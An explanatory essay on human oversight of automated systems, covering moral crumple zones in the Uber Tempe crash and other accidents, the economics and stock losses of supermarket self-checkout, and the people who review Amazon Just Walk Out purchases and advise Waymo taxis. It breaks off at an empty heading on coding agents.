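Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. It can happen without anybody intending it.

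Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed "human error", meaning the operators' error. But the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

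The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again.

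Elish points out that American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot appears to be the only part of the system that failed.

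Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Operators are more likely to become moral crumple zones after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which they could have done something differently.

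Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common moral crumple zones are. "Little control" is also a matter of degree. The Air France pilots had more than four minutes before the crash, and Elish accepts that they should at first have known how to recover. Deciding whether someone was a moral crumple zone therefore requires knowing what they could have done and who else was blamed.

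### The Uber crash in Arizona

Elish also discusses a crash in which the operator's lapse was more obvious. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The table shows the final seconds, as described in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

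| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend and enters a straight stretch | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision but delays braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to delay braking | Looks up |
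| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at about 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

Vasquez's phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Camera footage showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had last touched it about 19 minutes earlier.

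The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had a clear view, a brake pedal and a steering wheel, so she had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island.

Uber had made her attention more important by removing other protections. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path. To avoid reacting to false alarms, engineers had programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere.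 In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Shops that turn off their scales also accept less protection in return for fewer false alarms, and rely on a person to notice what the scales would have detected. In late 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Previously, one operator watched the road and the other recorded what the car did. Giving both jobs to one person allowed Uber to put more cars on the road.

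Uber also had little idea whether its operators were paying attention. The cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In less than a year, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and the company had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

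The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A critic writing for Visual Expert called the finding of probable cause "highly surprising", given the rest of the analysis. The criticism has some merit, because the same report describes humans as very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that he called the failings of both the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

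The NTSB does not decide legal liability. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*). She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

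The moral crumple zone fits this case only in part. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death, so blaming her was not a mistake. Uber also faced consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and drew severe public criticism. But prosecutors charged only Vasquez, even though Uber had more control over the risk and could make changes that she could not. When the company resumed testing nine months later, it had put a second operator back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted operators and supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds.

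### The case for holding operators responsible

The prosecutor in Vasquez's case, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that the defendant "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber told its operators not to use phones. Anyone who accepts a job on which other people's lives depend owes those people some care, whatever the employer's faults. Elish also considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

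People's natural difficulty with monitoring can explain why an operator's mind wanders after half an hour, but it is a weaker excuse for watching a television show. Vasquez took out her phone and put it by the centre console about 15 minutes before she set off, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why it was there. The NTSB nonetheless regards her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and she may have concluded from uneventful trips that looking away was safe.

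None of this means the operator must take all the blame. Two people, or a person and a company, can each be fully responsible for the same death if either could have prevented it. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share some of the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, but did not ask the judge to excuse her completely.

The other argument for holding operators responsible is that fear of punishment keeps them alert. Fear may well discourage deliberate misconduct, but Uber's experience suggests that a severe penalty is not enough. Its operators already risked dismissal for using a phone, yet the company caught 18 of them doing so even though it rarely checked. The threat would probably have worked better if operators had expected supervisors to check.

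Punishment is less likely to prevent unintended lapses. In Mackworth's experiments, urging people to pay attention did not stop their vigilance declining, whereas feedback on their performance did help. Fear of prison is a much stronger motive than a researcher's request, so the experiments do not show that punishment would fail. But fear also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. Uber encouraged operators to report their own breaches of the rules, including some they could be fired for. A company that relies on such reports may learn of a dangerous habit only after an accident.

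### What real authority consists of

Blame is fairest when the operator had the authority to prevent the harm, starting with the right to stop the system. Vasquez had that right because she could take control of the car at any moment. The operators at Three Mile Island could shut off pumps, but managers had decided to keep the reactor running despite the faulty pipe. An attendant who can refuse a sale but cannot close two of eight machines at a busy time has no control over the workload.

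The right to stop is of little use without time to notice a problem, understand it and act. An alert a fifth of a second before impact gave Vasquez no useful warning. The Air France pilots had minutes, but the stall warning misled them, so they also needed better information. At a busy checkout, clearing alerts can use up the time the attendant needs to notice and understand problems.

People also need protection from punishment when they stop the system, even if the alarm turns out to be false. A month before the crash, Uber sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. This was the right kind of protection, but the NTSB found that Uber had communicated nothing else to its operators about fatigue. Some laws now require organisations to give human overseers authority, but that authority does not help much if overseers are punished for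 using it.

The same problem can arise when a worker takes a break. Annick, another BigGrocery cashier, once needed the toilet when nobody could replace her for three minutes. She closed her till and went anyway, and the customers grumbled at her.

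## Jobs, costs and the incentive to understaff

A spare employee could have covered Annick's three-minute absence, but the shop would have had to pay that employee for the rest of the shift. Saving on wages is a major reason retailers install self-checkouts. The machines save less than the drop in payroll, because customers take over some of the work and shops lose more stock.

### So-so technology

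According to Brookings, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use self-checkout as an example of what they call "so-so technologies", which displace workers but raise productivity only a little.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, automation lowers the demand for labour by taking over some of employees' tasks (the displacement effect) and raises it by letting firms produce more cheaply (the productivity effect). If a firm cuts its prices, customers buy more from it or spend what they save elsewhere, which raises demand for workers in tasks that have not been automated. Automation can also create new tasks, such as the attendant's. Workers as a group can therefore gain from a machine that replaces some of them if the productivity effect is large enough.

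A rough formula gives the size of the productivity gain:

productivity gain ≈ automated tasks' share of costs × proportional saving on those tasks

As an invented example, take a supermarket with sales of €20 million a year and costs of about the same. Its staff work 100,000 hours at €20 an hour. Self-checkouts replace 15,000 hours of cashiers' work, which cost €300,000, or 1.5% of the shop's costs. The machines cost €60,000 a year, and attendants work 6,000 hours, which costs another €120,000. The shop now pays €180,000 for work that used to cost €300,000, a saving of 40%:

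1.5% × 40% = 0.6%

The shop has cut staff time by 9% to reduce its costs by 0.6%. Even if it passed the whole saving on to customers, a 0.6% price cut would not raise food sales by the nearly 10% needed to bring back the lost hours.

Better machines would not change this much, because checkout work is a small part of a supermarket's spending. Even perfect machines that cost nothing and needed no attendants would cut this shop's costs by only 1.5% and remove 15,000 hours of work instead of 9,000.

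An MIT report that Brookings quotes contrasts self-checkout with electric lighting, which helped people do their work instead of replacing them. It also argues that self-checkout probably raises productivity somewhat, since otherwise shops would have kept their cashiers. That is a fair assumption if shops know what the machines cost them, but for years many did not know this.

### Speed, queues and privacy

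The shop in the example counts only its own costs, not the time its customers now spend scanning. The economist Daniel Hamermesh, in IZA World of Labor's *Self-checkout and Neo-Luddism* (2019), cites a study by Lester Lusher, Geoffrey Schnorr and Rebecca Taylor which found that each item takes longer at a self-checkout than with a cashier. *Unemployment Insurance as a Worker Indiscipline Device?* (2022), by the same three researchers, used till records from the Great Recession to measure individual cashiers' speed and found that they worked slightly more slowly when unemployment benefits were more generous.

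Taylor and Lusher later studied records from 2008 to 2011 from a supermarket chain around Washington, D.C., with Rebecca Cardinali and Sofia Villas-Boas. According to the University of Illinois' *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*, a transaction with a cashier was on average 100 seconds shorter than one at self-checkout. Self-checkout was new to these customers, so the gap may be smaller now.

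If the supermarket in the example has 800,000 purchases a year and half go through self-checkout, an extra 100 seconds on each of those purchases means customers spend about 11,000 more hours a year at the machines. The shop saves 9,000 hours of paid work.

However, customers may get much of this time back through shorter queues. If a cashier takes a minute per customer and self-checkout customers take 160 seconds each, six self-checkouts with one attendant can serve 2.25 customers a minute, compared with the cashier's one. The shop can then serve more than twice as many people with the same staff time, and it does not have to call someone to open a till when a crowd arrives.

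Hamermesh thinks shorter waits will more than make up for slower scanning, at least for some people. On this view, customers move between the queues until both take about the same total time, and if the machines saved nobody any time, people would stop using them. This argument holds only if customers have a real choice, because a shop that closes most of its staffed tills can make self-checkout the quicker option without making anybody's visit shorter than before.

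Some customers also value privacy. In the Washington data, 19% of all items went through self-checkout, compared with 42% of condoms and 43% of pregnancy tests. The difference held even when the customer was buying a lot or had fruit and vegetables to weigh. Sales of condoms, bowel treatments and medicines for yeast infections rose after the machines arrived, while sales of period products did not. Taylor suggests that people will buy what they need regardless of embarrassment but may put off embarrassing purchases they can do without.

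The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Dangerous Economist's *Does automation reduce stigma?* (2025), describes the effects on total sales as "positive but noisy", so the evidence that people switch tills is stronger than the evidence that they buy more. It also estimates that customers accept 8.5 cents' worth of extra time for the privacy, or about 20 seconds for someone who values their time at $15 an hour. The benefit is small and applies to few purchases.

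Customers preferred a cashier for fresh produce, flowers and large bags of dog food. Taylor concludes that customers benefit most from having both staffed and self-service tills, which a shop can offer only if it keeps paying cashiers.

### What happened to cashiers' jobs

There is little good evidence on whether self-checkout has reduced the number of cashiers, although shops have used it for 40 years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.6 million cashiers in 2019 and about 3.3 million in 2023, but the pandemic and the growth of online shopping happened over the same period, so the drop cannot be attributed to self-checkout alone.

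*From Human Cashiers to Machine* (2025) is one of the few studies with a comparison group. A large Korean retailer installed self-service machines in some of its stores, and the study compares how those stores changed with how the others changed over the same period. This comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to all the stores at once, such as a recession. Stores that installed the machines had fewer cashiers at their staffed tills afterwards. Those tills also handled fewer purchases, though the average purchase was larger.

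The remaining cashiers were less productive than before, because their workload had fallen by more than their numbers. American cashiers told Moradi and colleagues that they now did more lifting and scanning. Both findings can be true, since a cashier can handle heavier purchases and also wait longer between customers. A shop may keep a cashier on a quiet till because some customers insist on being served by one. The Korean retailer sells office supplies, so results could differ at a supermarket. A drop in the number of cashiers also does not show how many lost their jobs, since the store may have moved them to other work.

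Otherwise, the evidence is mostly what people in the trade say, and they disagree. A retail manager told the researchers whose work Brookings describes, "You've eliminated four jobs", whereas Andrews's managers said they had not cut hours. Both could be right about their own stores. A count of jobs would not show shorter shifts, which can harm hourly workers as much as redundancies do, because some American employers provide health insurance only to people who work enough hours.

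Hamermesh argues that even the total effect on shop workers is uncertain, because competition will make retailers pass their savings on as lower prices, which will increase sales. He was writing against a union-backed proposal in Oregon to limit each store to two machines. The so-so argument is a good reply to his point about prices, because savings of well under 1% will not increase sales much. His other point is harder to dismiss. Cashiers would also have more work if the law banned barcodes and shops had to put a price sticker on every tin, but nearly everyone would be worse off.

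### Bank tellers, petrol attendants and telephone operators

Other jobs have gone through similar changes for long enough to show how differently they can turn out.

| Job | Who or what took over the work | What happened to the jobs | Work that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | Cash machines, with customers operating them | Held up for decades, then fell sharply | Advising and selling to customers |
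| Petrol attendant | Customers | About a quarter fewer attendants per pump | Taking payment and, later, running a shop |
| Telephone operator | Switching machines, with callers dialling | Most of the jobs disappeared | Long-distance calls and enquiries |

People who think automation does little harm to jobs often cite bank tellers. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen described how the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13 as American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines. Branches then cost less to run, so banks opened over 40% more of them in cities. Multiplying the two changes gives about 93% of the original number of urban tellers. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time dealing with customers' other needs.

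This is an example of the productivity effect, but over the same period American states and then Congress also relaxed limits on where banks could open branches, so banks would probably have opened many of the new ones anyway. The number of tellers later fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers moved to online and phone banking and banks closed branches. Phones could replace most branch visits, whereas cash machines had replaced only part of what happened there. Someone looking at the figures in 2005 would therefore have been much more optimistic than someone looking at them today.

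Self-service petrol is closer to self-checkout, because the pump changed little and the customer took over the work. In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek used census records of American petrol stations and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones. Each employee then looks more productive in official statistics, which include the petrol sold but not the customer's labour. Filling a tank is quick and easy to learn, and drivers seldom buy much more petrol because they pump it themselves. Many stations later opened convenience shops, which gave staff other work.

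For telephone operators, the change was faster and more complete. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American network, city by city. Because cities changed over at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) could compare those that had just lost their operators with those that had not.

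Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because offices, restaurants and other employers took on more of them. But ten years later, women who were already operators at the time of the change were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have left work altogether or to be in a lower-paid occupation. An economy can adjust to automation within a generation even if the people who held the old jobs never recover their position.

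The size of the productivity effect explains part of the difference between these cases. Cheaper branches gave banks a reason to open more, but cheaper checkouts give a supermarket chain little reason to open more stores. The share of the job that the technology takes over also matters. A bank with cash machines still needed tellers, while an automatic exchange needed hardly anyone to connect a local call. On both counts, self-checkout looks most like self-service petrol, with fewer staff per till, but still some, and a gradual decline in jobs instead of a collapse.

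At a petrol station, the pump measures the fuel and sets the price, so a driver cannot easily pass off premium petrol as something cheaper. A self-checkout, however, relies on the customer to identify the goods, so a shop that removes cashiers also removes people who would have noticed mistakes.

### What shops lose

Adrian Beck, who wrote the ECR Retail Loss report of 2018, estimated that for every 1% of sales that goes through self-checkout, a shop should expect to lose one extra basis point, or 0.01% of all its sales. In other words, about 1% of whatever goes through the machines disappears. The supermarket in the example takes €10 million through its self-checkouts, so it loses:

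€10,000,000 × 1% = €100,000

At €20 an hour, that would pay for 5,000 more hours of staff time a year, or nearly 14 hours a day. It would also use up most of the €120,000 that the shop saved, leaving its costs only 0.1% lower than before, for the same 9,000 hours of lost work.

The estimate depends partly on Beck's judgement. In the video data behind it, unscanned goods came to 0.44 basis points for each 1% of sales. Beck raised this to 1 to allow for mistakes the video could not capture, such as weighing grapes as carrots or leaving without paying. But both companies that supplied the data had turned their scales off, so a shop with working scales might lose less. At 0.44, the example shop would lose €44,000 and keep well over half its saving.

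Beck also looked at stores with different levels of self-checkout use. Compared with stores where a little over 30% of transactions went through self-checkout, those in the low 40s lost about 5 basis points more, and those between 55% and 60% lost 21 more. That is 0.5 to 0.9 basis points for each extra 1% of transactions. Beck could not adjust for other differences between the stores, and busy city-centre shops may have both more self-checkout use and more theft. Still, the estimate of 1 basis point does not look wildly wrong.

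The figure sounds more alarming if a shop's earlier losses were low. The 2018 report took average grocery losses to be 0.67% of sales, so an extra 0.5% was a rise of 75%. ECR Retail Loss's 2022 report used a baseline of 1.5%, which made the same extra loss a rise of about 30%.

The best recent figures come from the 2026 University of Leicester study led by the criminologist Matt Hopkins. Losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after a store introduced self-checkout. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) adds that stores with the machines lost 33% more than comparable stores without them. If the stores without them lost between 0.67% and 1.5% of sales, the extra loss is between 0.2% and 0.5% of sales. Beck's estimate gives 0.41% for a store with 41% of its sales at self-checkout, the average in Hopkins's study, which is within this range but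 towards the upper end.

The two trade magazines that covered changes since 2018 give different impressions. The Grocer reported that losses linked to self-checkout have grown as a share of store sales, while Convenience Store reported that total losses are no higher. Both can be true if shops have got better at preventing other losses, so the report on total losses is weak evidence that shops have learned to manage self-checkouts.

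The errors behind these losses differ widely in cost. A missed scan costs an average of €2.50 and choosing the wrong product from the menu costs €1.50, but a walkaway costs €88, as much as 35 missed scans. An attendant who spends an hour clearing small alerts and overlooks one customer leaving with a full trolley may have saved the shop nothing. One retailer that installed exit gates had 28% fewer walkaways, and The Grocer reported that the retailer's losses also fell by 30 to 40 basis points over a year, which would be worth €60,000 to €80,000 in the example shop. A single retailer's result may be unusually good, but it shows that shops have options besides accepting the losses or hiring more people.

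CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales* reports a much higher figure from a study by Grabango, which sold a rival checkout technology. The study put losses at self-checkout at 3.5% of sales, more than 16 times those at staffed tills. At that rate, losses in the example would be €350,000 a year, more than the replaced cashiers had cost. The study covered only about 5,000 transactions, and Grabango had an obvious interest in the result, so Beck's and Hopkins's figures are better guides.

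### Why some retailers changed their minds

If self-checkout costs nearly as much as it saves, we would expect some retailers to give it up. A few have, though not all of them cite losses as the reason. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the British supermarket chain Booths removed the machines from nearly all its stores after customers complained, and said it was choosing "actual intelligence" over artificial intelligence. Booths kept them in two of its busiest stores, where shorter queues matter most.

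Target kept self-checkout but limited it to ten items. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the company said this made checkout 8% faster at both self-service and staffed tills. Target gave its employees new training at the same time, so the limit may not account for the whole improvement, and the company has an interest in presenting its policy as a success. But the result is plausible, because customers make fewer mistakes on small purchases, and those with full trolleys get a cashier who scans faster than they do. The Chamber also notes that the limit makes the self-checkout area easier for employees to monitor.

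Walmart, Target and Albertsons have been moving towards "assisted checkout", in which customers scan their goods but employees stay involved in steps such as weighing produce or taking payment. Early users told Food Trade News (2025) that the improvement was consistent but not dramatic. Assisted checkout gives up part of the original saving, since the shop again has to pay people to stand near the machines.

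*Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in an annual industry survey, only about a third of retailers planned to invest in self-checkout in 2026, significantly fewer than the year before. Many of the others may already have all the machines they want, so the survey does not show that two-thirds are removing them. Santiago Gallino, a professor at Wharton, expects the machines to stay because they let a shop with a small staff cope with busy times.

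### Why supervision is easy to cut

Retailers took decades to learn what self-checkout was costing them. Savings on wages show up in the next payroll, but missing stock shows up only when a shop counts what is on its shelves, which many do once a year. Even then, the count does not show whether a missing bottle of whisky went unscanned, fell off a pallet or was stolen from the shelf.

In the example, suppose a manager cuts 2,000 of the attendants' 6,000 hours. The shop saves €40,000, and everyone can see who saved it. If losses then rise by €60,000, the decision was a mistake. But the stock count showing that total losses have gone from, say, €300,000 to €360,000 may come up to a year later. By then, prices, staff and local crime may all have changed, and the manager may have moved to another store.

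The people Beck interviewed in 2018 described this happening. One said everybody had known for years that self-checkout had a cost, but the managers running the stores could dismiss it because nobody had properly worked it out. Another complained that colleagues developing the machines would not believe data showing higher losses and blamed other causes. A third thought the company might have introduced self-checkout very differently if it had had the figures at the start. Most of the interviewees dealt with losses in their jobs and had an interest in being proved right, but later figures suggest they were right.

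This does not prove that shops have too few attendants. An extra 2,000 hours would cost the example shop €40,000, so they would pay for themselves only if they prevented at least 40% of the €100,000 that goes missing at the machines. Nobody seems to have measured whether they would. Hopkins's study includes active staff supervision among the promising measures, but it gives reductions only for gates, screens and software. Managers will tend to choose certain savings over an unmeasured benefit, and they may sometimes be right.

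Some effects of cutting supervision never appear in the shop's accounts. Customers wait for help, and attendants face abuse. In the 2022 survey, 32% of respondents said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly in their self-checkout area, and those who watched more machines reported it more often. The workload may not be the cause, because busier stores may have both more machines per attendant and more angry customers. However, many respondents did blame staffing and unreliable machines.

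Lost loyalty may eventually show up in a shop's accounts, but the shop would struggle to recognise it. Gallino says the grocery executives he talks to understand stock losses, but find it much harder to tell whether customers leave because of clumsy machines or for some other reason. Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* reports that people who used staffed tills were more loyal to the store. However, loyal customers may prefer to see a cashier they know, in which case removing the machines would not make anyone else more loyal.

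Shops bear the loss when stock goes missing, so they had a strong financial reason to measure it, yet they went without good figures for years. An organisation has even less reason to pay for supervision when the errors harm somebody else. Uber saved a salary on every trip by cutting the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and one of those cars then hit and killed a pedestrian.

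### Models of fallback skill

Economists have begun to model a similar decision about skill. A firm with a good AI system must decide how much work to leave to it and how much to give employees so that they stay skilled enough to take over when it fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Google, where AI generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it.

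Their model covers two periods. An employee's skill, from 0 to 1, is the share of a standard workload they can complete correctly without help. The AI's capability is how well it performs when it works, and its reliability is how often it works. The firm chooses the employee's "engagement", which is how much of the work goes through the employee instead of the AI alone. Employees in the model are worse at the job than the AI, so engaging them lowers output today but maintains or improves skills that may be useful later.

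Some simplified arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why a firm might not give employees practice. Suppose the AI completes 90% of a workload correctly when it works, and the employee would complete 50%. Giving the employee a fifth of the work while the AI is working lowers output by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 8% of a workload. If the AI works half the time, the average loss is 4%. The employee's extra skill is useful only when the AI isn't working, which is also half the time, so the employee's completion rate has to rise by only 8 percentage points for the firm to recover the loss in the next period. If the AI works 90% of the time, the average loss rises to 7.2%, and the extra skill is useful only a tenth of the time. The employee's completion rate would then have to rise by 72 points, from 50% to 122%, which is impossible.

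The calculation changes if failures do more harm than a lost piece of work. If each piece of work left undone during a failure costs ten times as much as usual, a rise of 0.072 is enough. A firm that does not pay for that harm has no reason to include it in the calculation.

Singh and colleagues find that the firm's choice depends heavily on whether employees can leave. If they cannot, the firm values their skill only as a backup, and it engages its least skilled employees most because they have the most to learn. If they can leave, and standard salaries across the industry prevent firms from competing on pay, the firm can attract people by offering work that builds their skills. This appeals most to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth most to them in the labour market. The firm may then give those people the most practice and beginners the least.

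In the model, more reliable AI makes a backup less necessary, but people learn best alongside a system that mostly works and sometimes fails. A firm may therefore engage people most when reliability is moderate. By contrast, when employees can leave, greater capability gives the firm more reason to offer them the chance to learn from the system, because they can learn more from a better one.

Mobility can also discourage training. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that a firm has little reason to pay for skills that employees can take to a competitor. Singh and colleagues find that this still holds if employees care only weakly about what a job will teach them. Even two identical firms may behave differently, with one training workers and the other hiring from the same pool without paying for training.

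The firm also has to get people to use their skills. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable, so a firm may prefer a less reliable system. This could happen under a simple scheme in which the firm pays a reviewer for each item unless an error gets through. If checking an item carefully takes €1 worth of effort and one item in ten is wrong, a careless reviewer loses a tenth of the pay, so the firm must offer at least €10 an item to make checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, it must offer €1,000, and it will pay this for almost every item. Paying only for errors caught would be cheaper, but then a reviewer might work carefully for months and earn nothing.

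These are all theoretical models, and they fit some jobs much better than others. An attendant can learn the machines in about an hour, so a supermarket that has let its attendants' skills fade can quickly train new ones. A hospital or a software company cannot replace its experts that quickly. Caosun and Aral (2026), whose model Singh and colleagues also describe, use the term "augmentation trap" for a situation in which a firm looks ahead, adopts AI for good reasons and still ends up with less skilled people. Gan and Gan's organisation with the strong checker made the same choice, although it bore the full cost of every error it missed. A firm has even less reason to train its own experts if it expects to hire them from competitors when something goes wrong, and if its competitors all expect the same, there may be no experts available to hire.

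## Who oversees AI systems today, and how far the checkout comparison holds

Some companies already employ people to check what AI systems do, in jobs that differ greatly in skill and power. The table compares three of these jobs.

| | Reviewers for Amazon's Just Walk Out shops | Remote assistants for Waymo's driverless taxis | Developers using coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they check | Video of what shoppers took | Situations a car cannot handle alone | The agent's plans, commands and code |
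| How many they oversee | Amazon gives no figure | About 43 cars for each person on duty | One agent, or sometimes three or four |
| What they can stop | A wrong receipt | Little directly, since they advise the car but do not drive it | Commands that need their approval, and code before its release |
| Preparation | Amazon gives no details | A driving licence, background checks and tests | Often years of programming |

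### The people behind Just Walk Out

Customers in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops don't scan anything. A report that workers in India had reviewed about 70% of transactions made the system look like another case of pseudo-automation, with distant employees doing the work instead of customers. Amazon (2024) replied that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts".

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. Kumar said people did review some purchases before the customer got a receipt, mainly when the software's confidence was below or close to a set threshold. He called this a very small percentage but would not give the figure. He also said staff had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in Amazon's larger shops, though not while the system was producing the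 receipts. He said 700 in every 1,000 "sounds high".

The dispute is therefore mostly about when and why people watched the videos. The work may feel much the same to the reviewer either way, since it involves looking at a clip and recording who took what. But a reviewer can stop a wrong charge only by seeing the clip before the receipt goes out. Labelling clips afterwards can only help prevent future wrong charges. Neither Kumar nor Amazon's statement gives the reviewers' pay or training.

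Sending people only the doubtful cases saves labour, but it misses purchases that the software identifies confidently but wrongly. Kumar accepted that the system "can't audit itself", and said people also check a small sample of videos for accuracy. That sample will reveal confident mistakes only if it includes purchases for which the software reported high confidence. Customers have a reason to complain when they pay too much but not when they pay too little, so complaints can't replace these checks.

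Amazon removed the system from its larger American grocery shops in 2024 and replaced it with trolleys that scan goods and show a running total. One reason was that Amazon kept changing the shops' layouts and products, and would have had to retrain the software each time. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would close its remaining 15 Go shops and 57 Fresh shops. Amazon said it had not found the right economic model for expanding them.

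The technology has done better in other companies' shops. More than 140 locations had it in 2024 and more than 360 in 2026, many of them small shops in places such as stadiums and hospitals. 365 Retail Markets (2026) announced another in September, at a college in Washington State.

### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi's software cannot resolve a situation, such as confusing roadworks, a person at a remote centre can advise it. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 of these assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026).

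One assistant for every 43 Waymo cars may be enough, even though many checkout attendants struggle with nine machines, because the assistants do not have to watch every car. Their workload depends on how often cars need help. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. That comes to about one minute and 45 seconds of an assistant's time per ride, which is plenty if most rides need no help.

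The assistants may also be able to share the work, which a lone attendant cannot do. In the simple queueing formula used earlier, customers waited an average of 160 seconds for an attendant who was busy 80% of the time. If 70 assistants were equally busy and just as quick, and any of them could take any request, only about 5% of requests would have to wait, and the average wait would be well under a second.

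This calculation assumes that cars need help independently of one another. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars could need help at once, and 70 people might be far too few. Some of the 70 also belong to a special team that deals with crashes, so they may not be free for ordinary requests.

Remote assistants have less power than the operator in Uber's test car. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they cannot steer or drive the car, and only the crash team can move one that has stopped. An assistant could not have braked for Elaine Herzberg, so the car has to handle emergencies by itself. This makes the assistant less likely to be blamed for a sudden crash, although they could still be blamed for one that followed bad advice.

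Waymo requires its remote assistants to hold a driving licence. It checks their driving history and criminal record, and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Senator Markey's office (2026) put 14 questions to seven American operators, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and only Waymo reported using remote assistants overseas. Assistants' qualifications and response times also varied widely. Markey argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver, and his office published the findings with a letter to the federal road safety regulator.

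### Developers and their coding agents

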